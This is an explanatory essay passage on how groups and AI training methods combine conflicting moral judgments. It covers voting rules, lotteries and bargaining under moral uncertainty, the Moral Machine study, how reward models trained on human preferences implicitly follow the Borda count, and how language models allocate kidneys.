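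The hundred people can illustrate the proof. Suppose that with 40 votes for L, 35 for N and 25 for E, some rule made N win or tie for first place. If five people then switched from L to N, N would have to win outright, by positive responsiveness. But the totals would now be 35 for L and 40 for N, the original totals with the names exchanged, so a neutral rule must give L the result N had before, a win or a tie. N can't win outright if L wins or ties, so N can't have won or tied in the original vote. The same argument with fifteen people switching from L to E rules out E.

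Goodin and List agree with the philosopher Michael Dummett that the number of people who think an option worst matters as much as the number who think it best, and they don't claim that people should name only one norm. If people can approve of several options, similar conditions support approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals. Among the general practitioners whom Krütli and colleagues surveyed, approval voting would have chosen prognosis over sickest-first.

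Which camp is largest also depends on how finely one divides them. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 10% confident in egoism and 90% confident in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, so that each version gets 9%. If this person follows their most probable theory, they will act as an egoist, even when all ten versions of utilitarianism forbid it. A group can avoid this by counting support for actions instead of norms. The forty people who would allow the hospital to treat Ana would still count as forty if they were split into ten camps of four. But this count ignores how bad the other sixty think treating her would be.

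### Choosing the norm that fewest people reject

If last choices matter, the group could pick the norm that the fewest people rank last. That is E in profile A and L in profile B, the same winners as under the Borda count.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example of why a decision should take into account more than each theory's first choice. A judge is sure that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial (which would probably avoid a riot) or acquit. She is 35% confident in a theory that ranks these options, from best to worst, as convict, retrial, acquit. She is 34% confident in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Convicting has the most support as a first choice, by one percentage point, but the judge is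 certain that a retrial is at least second best. It seems clear that she should order the retrial.

A rule that counts only last choices is easy to sabotage. If somebody nominates selling the dose to the highest bidder, everyone will rank that last, and L, N and E will tie with no last choices. The Borda count, which MacAskill and colleagues favour for theories that only rank options, avoids this problem because the new norm gives each of the others the same hundred extra points. The Borda count is still vulnerable when supporters nominate several versions of one norm, as L's did with three thresholds.

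MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda count to rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, because such rules can punish people for voting. Sixteen people might rank four options like this:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | D, A, C, B |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | C, D, B, A |

Every option loses to some other, so a common fallback picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. D wins, because its worst defeat is by 10 to 6. Suppose four more people join, all with the ranking C, D, B, A. D now loses to C by 14 to 6, while B's worst defeats are by only 11 to 9, so B wins. The four newcomers all prefer D to B, so they would have got a better result by not taking part. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule of this type can produce such a result. The problem arises only with four or more options, so a group choosing between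 L, N and E can avoid it.

### Mixing the norms

The group could instead combine the norms into one formula. For example, each patient could get a score of 0.40 × years + 0.35 × need + 0.25 × luck, where the weights are the camps' shares of support. Years is the patient's expected gain in years of life divided by the gain that counts as 1, which must be at least Ana's thirty years. Need is 1 for a patient who will die this week and 0 for a stable one, and luck is a random number between 0 and 1. The patient with the highest score gets the dose.

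| Gain that earns full marks | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Cleo's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 37.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| 32 years | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 60 years | 5.3% | 89.4% | 5.3% |

None of the hundred believes in this formula, but that isn't a decisive objection, because people can accept a compromise without thinking it ideal. Few trade unionists, for example, believe the wage they settled for is exactly just.

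It is more worrying that the scale for years, a technical detail, can raise Ben's chance from 25% to 89%. Setting the scale at the median of people's preferences would hardly be a compromise, because it would give Ana, Ben and Cleo exactly the chances that E would have given them. For these three patients, L's supporters want the shortest scale, N's supporters want the longest, and E's supporters want 32 years, which makes the chances equal. Thirty-two years is the median, so it beats any shorter scale by 60 to 40 and any longer one by 65 to 35.

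### What people consider a fair compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which ways of combining competing interests people prefer. Participants imagined that their local health department was choosing between three proposals affecting three equal groups, and picked "the best compromise". In one example, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

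| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A utilitarian would add up the benefits and choose proposal two. Multiplying the benefits instead favours proposal three, because a group that gets almost nothing lowers the product sharply. This method is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in a theory of bargaining. Other scenarios replaced money with days of waiting, travel time or years of life.

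When the two methods disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. When participants also saw charts, between 67% and 76% of answers matched the product. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. Without them, only 42% of answers matched the two methods when both favoured the same proposal, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that looks only at the worst-off group.

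This is good evidence that Americans, the only people surveyed, dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about moral norms, because nobody in the scenarios thought it wrong for another group to have cheaper visits, whereas sixty of the hundred think it wrong to treat Ana.

The product also needs a zero point. If every group were already saving $1,000 and we counted that as part of the benefit, proposal two would have the higher product. With norms, somebody would have to decide what counts as a camp getting nothing. A camp that rated an option at zero would make that option's product zero, so even a very small camp could veto it.

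### Drawing lots between the norms

Newberry and Ord suggest holding a vote and giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. L would have a 40% chance of governing the dose, N 35% and E 25%. If the hospital would toss a coin between Ana and Cleo under L, each of them would have about a 28% chance overall of getting the dose. Ben would have the best chance, about 43%, even though 65 people think it would be wrong to choose him.

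A lottery gives every camp some chance, and nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite norm. It also gives large camps a reason to compromise. Suppose everyone rates their own norm 10, the other two norms 0 and some mixed rule 5. Under plurality rule, L's supporters expect to win, so they have no reason to accept the mixed rule. Under the lottery, L's supporters expect only 4 on average, N's 3.5 and E's 2.5. If all hundred people voted for the mixed rule instead, it would be certain to win and everyone would do better, with a 5.

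The lottery may pick something terrible. If one person in the hundred wants to sell the dose, there is a 1% chance that the hospital will have to sell it. Newberry and Ord avoid this for a single uncertain person by imagining a "moral parliament", in which each theory has delegates in proportion to that person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes then wins. Real people would notice if they were repeatedly deceived in this way. A real group could instead exclude norms with less than, say, 10% support, though people in very small camps would then have no chance of having their norm chosen.

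Supporters of L and N may also object that a lottery concedes too much to E. The draw picks a norm rather than a patient, but Ana might understandably see no difference.

### Taking turns

A hospital that treats many patients can divide its decisions among the norms. Before each case, each norm's credit goes up by its share of support (0.40 for L, 0.35 for N and 0.25 for E). The hospital then follows the norm with the most credit and subtracts one from that norm's credit. The first nine cases go to L, N, E, L, N, E, L, N and L. After twenty cases, the hospital has followed L eight times, N seven times and E five times, exactly in proportion to their support.

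Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a similar idea for charity. If a donor can't decide between a moral theory that favours deworming children abroad and one that favours local soup kitchens, they think she should split her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory. They point out that large philanthropists already do something like this.

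Turn-taking treats similar patients differently. Someone in Ana's position might get the dose on Monday but not on Tuesday, when it is N's turn. One can reply that a lottery does this too, and that without turns the same people might lose every vote.

A more serious problem is that the parts may not work together. If a treatment takes two doses, and L gives the first to Ana while N gives the second to Ben, neither patient recovers. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a flooding mine that has ten giraffes in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. The animals' lives count equally on the philosopher Peter Singer's view, but on Shelly Kagan's view, as the example presents it, a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's.

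| Action | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A (saves the giraffes) | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B (saves the canaries) | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither (saves some of each) | 16 | 8 |
| Use half the bricks on each shaft | 0 | 0 |

If someone equally torn between these views split the bricks, every animal would die. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that we should treat a proportional split only as a starting point for bargaining. Each theory gets an imaginary representative who owns a share of the resources and makes any deal that benefits both sides. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's bargaining theory to pick the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without one. If the bricks are split when there is no deal, the best deal is to block neither shaft, which gives a product of 128, compared with 100 for blocking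 either one.

Bargaining can also help when norms get their turns on the wrong cases. Suppose L decides a case that matters little to L's supporters and enormously to N's, and the next day the reverse happens. Both camps would have preferred to swap turns. Individuals can make similar mistakes. Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that people who always follow their most probable theory, or always use the Borda count, can make a series of choices that is worse than another available series according to every theory they take seriously.

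### Acting only on what every norm permits

John Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could each endorse the same basic principles of justice for their own moral reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because they think faith must be voluntary, and an atheist might support it because they think the state should stay out of religion. Rawls applied this idea mainly to constitutional basics, but people can try it on any decision by looking for actions that every norm permits.

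If exactly one of L, N and E is correct, any action that all three permit is permissible, and nobody has to work out which norm is correct. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, examine a similar argument about laws. If at least one reasonable person is right about each law, a government that enforces only laws that every reasonable person accepts will never enforce an unjustified one. But Barrett and Schmidt add that it may fail to enforce many justified laws, and the argument gives no reason to think this mistake is less serious than enforcing unjustified ones.

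In the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, there is no action that every norm permits. If the hospital does nothing for that reason, the dose expires and one more patient goes without. All three camps presumably think this is worse than giving the dose to the wrong person.

Barrett and Schmidt describe two ways to avoid an empty set of acceptable options. One is to count only people who are "reasonable", for instance those with basic liberal commitments. This could exclude somebody who wants to allocate doses by race, but the supporters of L, N and E all seem reasonable. The other is to lower the standard, so that an action passes if everyone considers it better than nothing. All four of the hospital's options then pass, so it still needs another way to choose between them.

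The lower standard is useful when everyone finds one law adequate but each alternative seems disastrous to somebody, because only the adequate law passes. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that governments should give real weight to whether all reasonable people can accept a law, but should sometimes override their objections when the moral stakes are high. That seems right, since otherwise a single reasonable objector could always block urgent action and keep the existing arrangement in place.

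### Letting each community follow its own norm

Many countries deal with religious disagreement by letting people practise different religions. The hundred people could try something similar by setting up three hospitals, one for each norm, and dividing a supply of 100 doses 40/35/25 among them, but this isn't possible with only one dose.

Amartya Sen's paradox about Lewd and Prude also applies to communities. Suppose two towns, Hill and Dale, each have the final say over whether their own clinic offers assisted dying. Hill opposes assisted dying everywhere, but if it must happen somewhere, Hill would prefer its own clinic, where chaplains could talk patients out of it. Dale supports assisted dying everywhere and most wants it offered in Hill, because Dale thinks patients there have suffered longest without it.

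| Town | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | neither clinic | only Hill's clinic | only Dale's clinic |
| Dale | only Hill's clinic | only Dale's clinic | neither clinic |

Dale may decide whether assisted dying is offered only at Dale's clinic or at neither clinic, and it prefers to offer it. Hill may decide whether it is offered only at Hill's clinic or at neither, and it prefers neither. If each town controls its own clinic, only Dale's will offer assisted dying. But both towns would rather have it only in Hill. So if we respect each town's choice about its own clinic, we must ignore a preference they share.

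One response is to let the two towns trade. Hill could agree to offer assisted dying if Dale agreed not to. In the original case, Sen objected to such a trade because enforcing the contract would mean policing what people read. Another response is to count only each town's wishes about its own clinic. That works well for tastes, but Hill's objection is a moral norm that covers Dale's patients too. Hill can consistently believe both that Dale is making a terrible mistake and that the decision is Dale's to make. This second response depends on people being willing to take that view.

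People are less likely to let each community follow its own norm when a community's choice harms someone who didn't agree to it. An unconscious patient, for example, doesn't choose which hospital the ambulance goes to. If patients could choose in advance, the sickest would probably register with N's hospital and those with most to gain with L's. Each hospital would then fill up with the patients its norm favours, so the norm would matter less and less in choosing between them.

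### One person with divided beliefs

Newberry and Ord use the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner and is unsure which moral theory is right.

| Theory (Kira's confidence in it) | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts (40%) | allowed | wrong | wrong |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts too (30%) | wrong | allowed | wrong |
| The welfare of all animals counts (10%) | wrong | wrong | allowed |
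| Eating pork is always wrong (20%) | wrong | allowed | allowed |

If Kira follows her most probable theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the meal most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If she takes the stakes into account, she probably orders the curry. Under the first theory, the only objection to the curry is that she would enjoy it less, while under the other theories there are much stronger objections to at least one of the other meals. A moral parliament would probably pick the curry too.

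The best-known way to take stakes into account is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Kira would score each meal under each theory, multiply each score by her confidence in that theory, and add up the results for each meal. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this whenever the theories' scores are comparable. But it isn't clear how many points of lost enjoyment equal one violation of an absolute ban on pork.

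High stakes can also let a very improbable theory determine the decision. Suppose Kira is 99% confident that driving to the restaurant is worth one point and that the insects she hits don't matter. She is 1% confident that each insect's death is as bad as a human's, at minus 1,000 points, and she expects to hit a hundred. The expected value of driving is about minus 999, so she stays at home. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes preventing this by either using the median score instead of the average or discarding extreme scores before averaging. The median would let Kira drive, but it would also let her drive if she were 40% confident that the insects mattered, which seems reckless.

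*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) suggests that when moral theories aren't comparable, a theory's influence should depend only on one's confidence in it, not on the size of the numbers it uses to rate actions. This resembles giving each person one vote however strongly they feel.

The comparison between a person and a group is useful, but the two differ in several ways. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a person uncertain between moral theories needn't worry about strategic voting, which is a serious weakness of the Borda count in a real group, where members can misrepresent their preferences. Kira can also dismiss a theory she finds 5% likely without wronging anyone, but a group that dismisses the views of five of its members owes them an explanation.

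The probability that L is correct depends on how reliable people are and how independently they formed their views, as well as on how many support it, so 40% support doesn't make L 40% likely to be correct. In *Accounting for Context*, a paper about AI, Szabo and Modgil (2025) use the share of people who support a theory as a stand-in for confidence in it. Barrett and Schmidt note that anyone who treats a society as having degrees of confidence must decide whose beliefs to count and how to combine them.

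Szabo and Modgil also argue that the weights should change with the situation. If consequences are hard to predict, for example, theories that depend on predicting them should count for less. This is sensible advice for one person. In a group, it could mean giving utilitarians less than a full vote whenever the future is unclear, and they would reasonably object.

### Disagreement about the procedure

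The hundred people may also disagree about which procedure to use. In profile A, each norm wins under a different procedure. If people judge procedures only by their results, L's 40 supporters will back plurality, N's 35 a runoff and E's 25 the Borda count. They would then rank the three procedures exactly as they rank the norms, so voting on the procedure wouldn't help, because each procedure would select itself.

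A person unsure about moral theories can face the same regress, since they may also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty. Barrett and Schmidt acknowledge this but think there are several plausible answers.

For groups, the usual answer is that people agree more easily on procedures than on norms. This has some merit because a procedure covers many decisions, and someone in the largest camp on scarce doses may be in the smallest on assisted dying. If people choose the procedure before they know how opinion will divide, they can't easily pick the one that favours their side, so they may care more about general features, such as whether it counts everyone equally.

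This works much less well when the camps are permanent. A religious minority with 25% of the votes on every moral question knows that plurality rule will probably never favour it and that turn-taking will give it a quarter of the decisions. It and the largest camp will probably disagree about the procedure for the same reasons they disagree about the norms. Some people also reject certain procedures on principle. Someone who thinks assisted dying is murder may deny that any vote could authorise it.

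People who agree on the general features of a method may also still disagree about which method to use. Goodin and List's theorem settles that choice for people who accept May's conditions and a ballot with one vote each, but E's supporters in profile A have good reason to want a ballot that records second choices. Even in the study by Moore and colleagues, where participants had nothing at stake, only 54% of answers favoured the more popular method when people saw the numbers alone.

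Groups usually settle such disputes with whatever procedure is already in place, often because a law or charter names someone to decide. The hundred's best argument for their existing procedure may be that they need one before the dose expires. All three camps can accept that argument, but it would support almost any other procedure equally well.

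## How automated systems are built to combine conflicting judgments

The same problem arises when developers train an automated system on many people's judgments. Training has to turn conflicting answers into one pattern of behaviour, and any arithmetic that does this is an aggregation rule, even if the developers never thought of it as one.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each dilemma, visitors chose between two outcomes that killed different groups of people or animals. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

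The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Individuals differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, but women did so more.

Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. The worldwide preference for the young conflicts with a German ethics commission's guidelines, which prohibit self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by age.

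As in the imaginary towns of Easton and Weston, these averages don't show which norms people hold. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. That could mean that three quarters of them always spare the young, or that everyone does so about three times in four.

The website also gave visitors no way to say that the car should ignore age or sex. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested a revised design and concluded that the original format had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. The visitors were self-selected, so they may not have been typical of their countries.

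### Averaging people's weights

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes using these answers to make decisions as well as to study opinion. The method has four steps.

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. For each person, estimate how much weight they give to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children who survive.
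3. Average everyone's weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, multiply each outcome's features by the average weights, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest total.

They applied this to 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. They intended it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law gave no answer.

The averaged model treats the population as a set of rankings scattered at random around one set of average scores. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the same option then wins under plurality, the Borda count and several other common rules, so it does not matter which of these rules is used.

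However, the averaging does this by removing the kind of disagreement that made the choice matter. In profile A, from the section on voting rules, L has the most first choices and the most last choices. Random scatter around a single average can't produce that pattern, because the option with the highest average score gets the most first choices and the fewest last ones. Averaging would therefore represent a group divided like profile A as a hundred people with the same preferences, apart from small random differences.

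Noothigattu and colleagues checked how much the averaging changed the results by comparing the averaged model's choices with those from a Borda count over each person's separate model. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This supports averaging as a fast substitute for the Borda count, but it doesn't show that the Borda count was the right rule. The individual models were also rough, since each person had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation, even 30 answers per person led to the right group decision only 84.3% of the time.

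The method works better with fewer, more committed participants. Some of the same researchers used it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations get donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees took part. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Researchers still use the Moral Machine answers to test aggregation rules. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set of weights to each of 137 countries and treats each country as a single voter, so a country with a thousand choices counts as much as one with millions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also uses countries as voters, and finds that a single model trained on the pooled answers seems to lean towards plurality and majority opinion.

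### What averaging does to a minority

One might expect averaging to give a minority influence in proportion to its size. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that it gives them less. They imagined a population with two groups, in which all members of a group have the same weights, and asked how often the averaged weights side with the minority when the groups disagree. Their model gives these results:

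| Share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 25% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 23% | 39% |
| One half | 20% | 37% |
| Two thirds | 16% | 34% |
| Five sixths | 9% | 26% |

The minority does worst when the groups disagree most. Opposed weights partly cancel when averaged, and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration, even though Feffer and colleagues scale everyone's weights to the same overall size so that nobody can gain by reporting larger numbers. Suppose 60% of people care only about the number of lives saved and 40% care only about whether pedestrians are crossing legally. If everyone is honest, the average weights are 0.6 for lives and 0.4 for legality, and the minority wins 37% of disputes. The minority could raise this to 46% by claiming that saving lives is bad, reporting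 weights of −0.67 for lives and 0.75 for legality.

But the majority can misreport its values too, and with greater effect. If it reports 0.75 for lives and −0.67 for legality while the minority is honest, the weights on legality cancel and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't improve on this by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a point where neither would gain by changing its report. Such a point may not exist. With a 40% minority, there is none if the groups disagree on more than about 77% of dilemmas.

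Real groups contain more variety than this, and Moral Machine visitors answered questions instead of stating weights. One visitor among 1.3 million would gain almost nothing by exaggerating. Exaggeration seems a more serious problem in a case like the food charity, where a few dozen people decide and each has an interest in the result.

Using the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person, like drawing lots between norms, rewards honesty and lets each group win disputes in proportion to its size. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance for a decision as serious as who dies in an accident.

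### Training from human feedback

Chatbot developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because people disagree about what makes an answer good. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The system produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one. Many people do this for many prompts.
3. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers.
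4. They adjust the system so that it gives answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person choosing answer y over answer z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Here r(y) is the score of y. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point gap gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

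The formula does not record who is choosing. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this treats people as interchangeable and their disagreements as random error about a shared truth. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when people really do disagree, fitting one set of scores amounts to aggregating their preferences in a way that is hard to see.

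Suppose the prompt asks who should get the last dose, the system has three answers, one based on each of L, N and E, and the hundred people rank these answers as in profile A. The best-fitting scores are about 0.34 for E, −0.07 for N and −0.27 for L.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| E against N | 65% | 60% |
| E against L | 60% | 65% |
| N against L | 60% | 55% |

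Every prediction is wrong by five points, but each pair of predicted shares adds up to the correct Borda count in profile A: 125 for E, 95 for N and 80 for L.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

A reward model's best-fitting scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does whenever those scores are finite, the model can give every answer any score, and the developers know what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

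Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Training minimises the average of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs. At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. This gives, for every answer y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

The right-hand side is how often y beats a randomly drawn answer, which is its Borda count on a different scale. The left-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

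The Borda count favours answers that are acceptable to many people over answers that some love and others hate. This can be a sensible compromise, although critics say it rewards blandness. It can also overrule a majority. If 60 people rank the norms L, E, N and 40 rank them E, N, L, then L has 120 points and E has 140. Training would score E highest even though 60% of people put L first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults that standard training inherits from the Borda count, along with sometimes failing to pick a Condorcet winner.

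The final step of training can turn a small lead in score into an answer the system gives almost every time. In the ideal case, the adjusted system's chance of giving answer y is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the system was originally equally likely to give each of the three answers, then in profile A with β = 1 it gives E's answer 45% of the time, N's 30% and L's 25%. With β = 10, it gives E's answer 98% of the time and L's about 0.2%, although L has the most supporters.

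Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on people's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the best-known of these, direct preference optimisation, has the same aggregation problem because it still assumes an implicit score for each answer.

Developers often ask several people about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many two-way majority votes they win. In the example where 60 people put L first, L wins both its votes, so the majority's first choice wins. E still wins in profile A. In profile B, where majority opinion forms a cycle, each norm wins one vote and all three tie. The drawback is that a 51 to 49 vote now counts the same as a unanimous one, so the size of the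 losing minority has no effect.

### Near-copies

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. These versions can change the winner under any method that resembles the Borda count, as with the three versions of L in the section on voting rules. Suppose the system has a second version of N's answer, N*, which everyone in profile A ranks just below N.

| Answer | Points without N* | Points with N* |
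|---|---|---|
| E | 125 | 190 |
| N | 95 | 195 |
| L | 80 | 120 |
| N* | | 95 |

N overtakes E because all hundred people prefer N to its copy, N*, while only 65 prefer E to N*. The Copeland rule would still pick E, because E beats every other answer, including N*.

People usually have no strong preference between two paraphrases, so a more realistic copy would roughly tie with the original. Such copies can also change the result. In profile B, L wins with 115 points, but if there are three versions of N's answer and people split evenly between any two of them, E wins with 220 points to L's 195. E benefits because it beats each version of N by 65 to 35.

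In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard training has this weakness and proposed a fix. Their method weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer, so answers in a crowded region get less weight. If the three versions of N share the weight that one version had, L wins profile B again. In a test on a single prompt, with language models standing in for the human judges, adding near-copies changed the weighted scores much less than the standard ones.

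The guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers, so near-copies must nearly tie with each other. It therefore doesn't cover N*, which loses to N by 100 to 0. Someone also has to define similarity, and two answers that differ by a single word, such as "not", can recommend opposite treatments.

### Overruling everyone

A real reward model calculates every answer's score from the same set of internal numbers. This lets it score answers that nobody has rated, but it can't set each score independently. As a result, it may rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. Researchers first proved this for simple models that add up weighted features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the result to some more flexible models, including small neural networks.

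The problem can arise even with one person and three answers that differ on two features. The person cares mostly about the second feature and a little about the first. Answer c is very slightly worse than b on the first feature and very slightly better on the second, so the person prefers c to b. Answer a is much better than both on the first feature, and the person likes it best. If the total size of the weights is limited, training puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because the answers differ most there. The system then ranks b above c, even though the person prefers c. With several people, the problem can arise without an explicit limit, because their disagreements limit the weights in a similar way.

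Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles as voters, which suits systems trained on a list such as "be helpful" and "be harmless". Such a system could score one answer above another that is better on every principle. They prove that, in simple models and under certain assumptions, developers can prevent this by choosing pairs of answers that are all equally far apart and whose differences cover all directions evenly. Real data would meet these conditions only approximately, and even when they hold exactly, the model's ranking can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

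### Methods that keep the disagreement

Another approach avoids reducing everyone's choices to one score. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a system to give answers that people would prefer to any rival system's at least half the time. When there is a Condorcet winner, the ideal result is to give that answer every time, so in profile A the system would always follow E. When there isn't one, the system mixes its answers. In profile B it would follow N 50% of the time, L 30% and E 20%. Each norm's share is proportional to the margin in the vote between the other two. On average, this mix would do at least as well as any rival system, but the shares don't match the norms' support, and two hospitals asking the same question could get different advice.

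Nash learning also comes with a guarantee about people's welfare, but any such guarantee has to be weak because choices reveal little about how much people have at stake. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this could happen if A is 0.4 points better than B for everyone. It could also happen if A is 0.7 points better for nine people in ten and 10 points worse for the tenth, in which case B is better on average. Procaccia and colleagues proved that in some populations, even with unlimited data of this kind, the estimate of people's average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

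Halpern and colleagues therefore compare methods by their worst case, which depends on how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When this reliability, η, is large, the best answer can be worth up to about η/2 times as much as what Nash learning delivers. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee better. For standard training, the worst-case factor is at least about η. Nash learning's advantage is in total welfare, which supporters of N or E may not accept as the goal. Near-copies of an answer can also change the mixture Nash learning produces, though exact copies don't.

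A third method trains several reward models together so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models preferring each one matches the share of people who prefer it. Halpern and colleagues write that the system could then show all the resulting answers, pick one at random or let the user choose. When no norm has a majority, showing several answers seems the most honest option, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs the system to decide who gets the dose.

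Matching the population on every pair also doesn't reveal how many people hold each norm. Here is another hundred people who divide on each pair exactly as profile A does:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | L, E, N |
| 25 | N, E, L |
| 25 | E, N, L |
| 10 | N, L, E |
| 10 | E, L, N |

In this group, L has 30 first choices, while N and E have 35 each. A set of reward models fitted to the two-way results could represent either group.

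Developers could learn more by asking each person more questions. If half of all choices favour L over N, everybody may be indifferent, or half may feel strongly each way. A single choice from each person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of views in a population, under some assumptions about its structure. Developers could then look for an answer that leaves no group very badly off, for example, rather than the one with the highest average. *Policy Aggregation* adapts approval voting, the Borda count and other voting rules to choose between whole patterns of behaviour when people have different goals.

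### Language models choosing between patients

Theorems about ideal training don't show how finished systems behave. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same choices between two kidney patients that earlier researchers had given to people. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking and number of dependents. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the study's exact figures may not hold for current models.

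When every consideration favored the same patient, more than 90% of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted and people were divided, most models often disagreed with the majority. For instance, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the opposite. Some models decided by a single factor. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of how ill that patient was or how much they drank.

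The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the most common one, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models the study lists. The comparison may be unfair, because a person asked the same question sixty times would probably also give the same answer almost every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one system repeatedly, so the spread of that system's answers is what matters. Disagreement among doctors gives different patients a chance, and that might be lost if the doctors all consulted the same model.

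In another experiment, the choices included flipping a coin. People used this option across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when Dickerson and colleagues reworded it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". A person who flips a coin may support something like E or may be unable to decide. Strong optimisation towards a single score could make the models' answers this uniform, but the study didn't test the cause.

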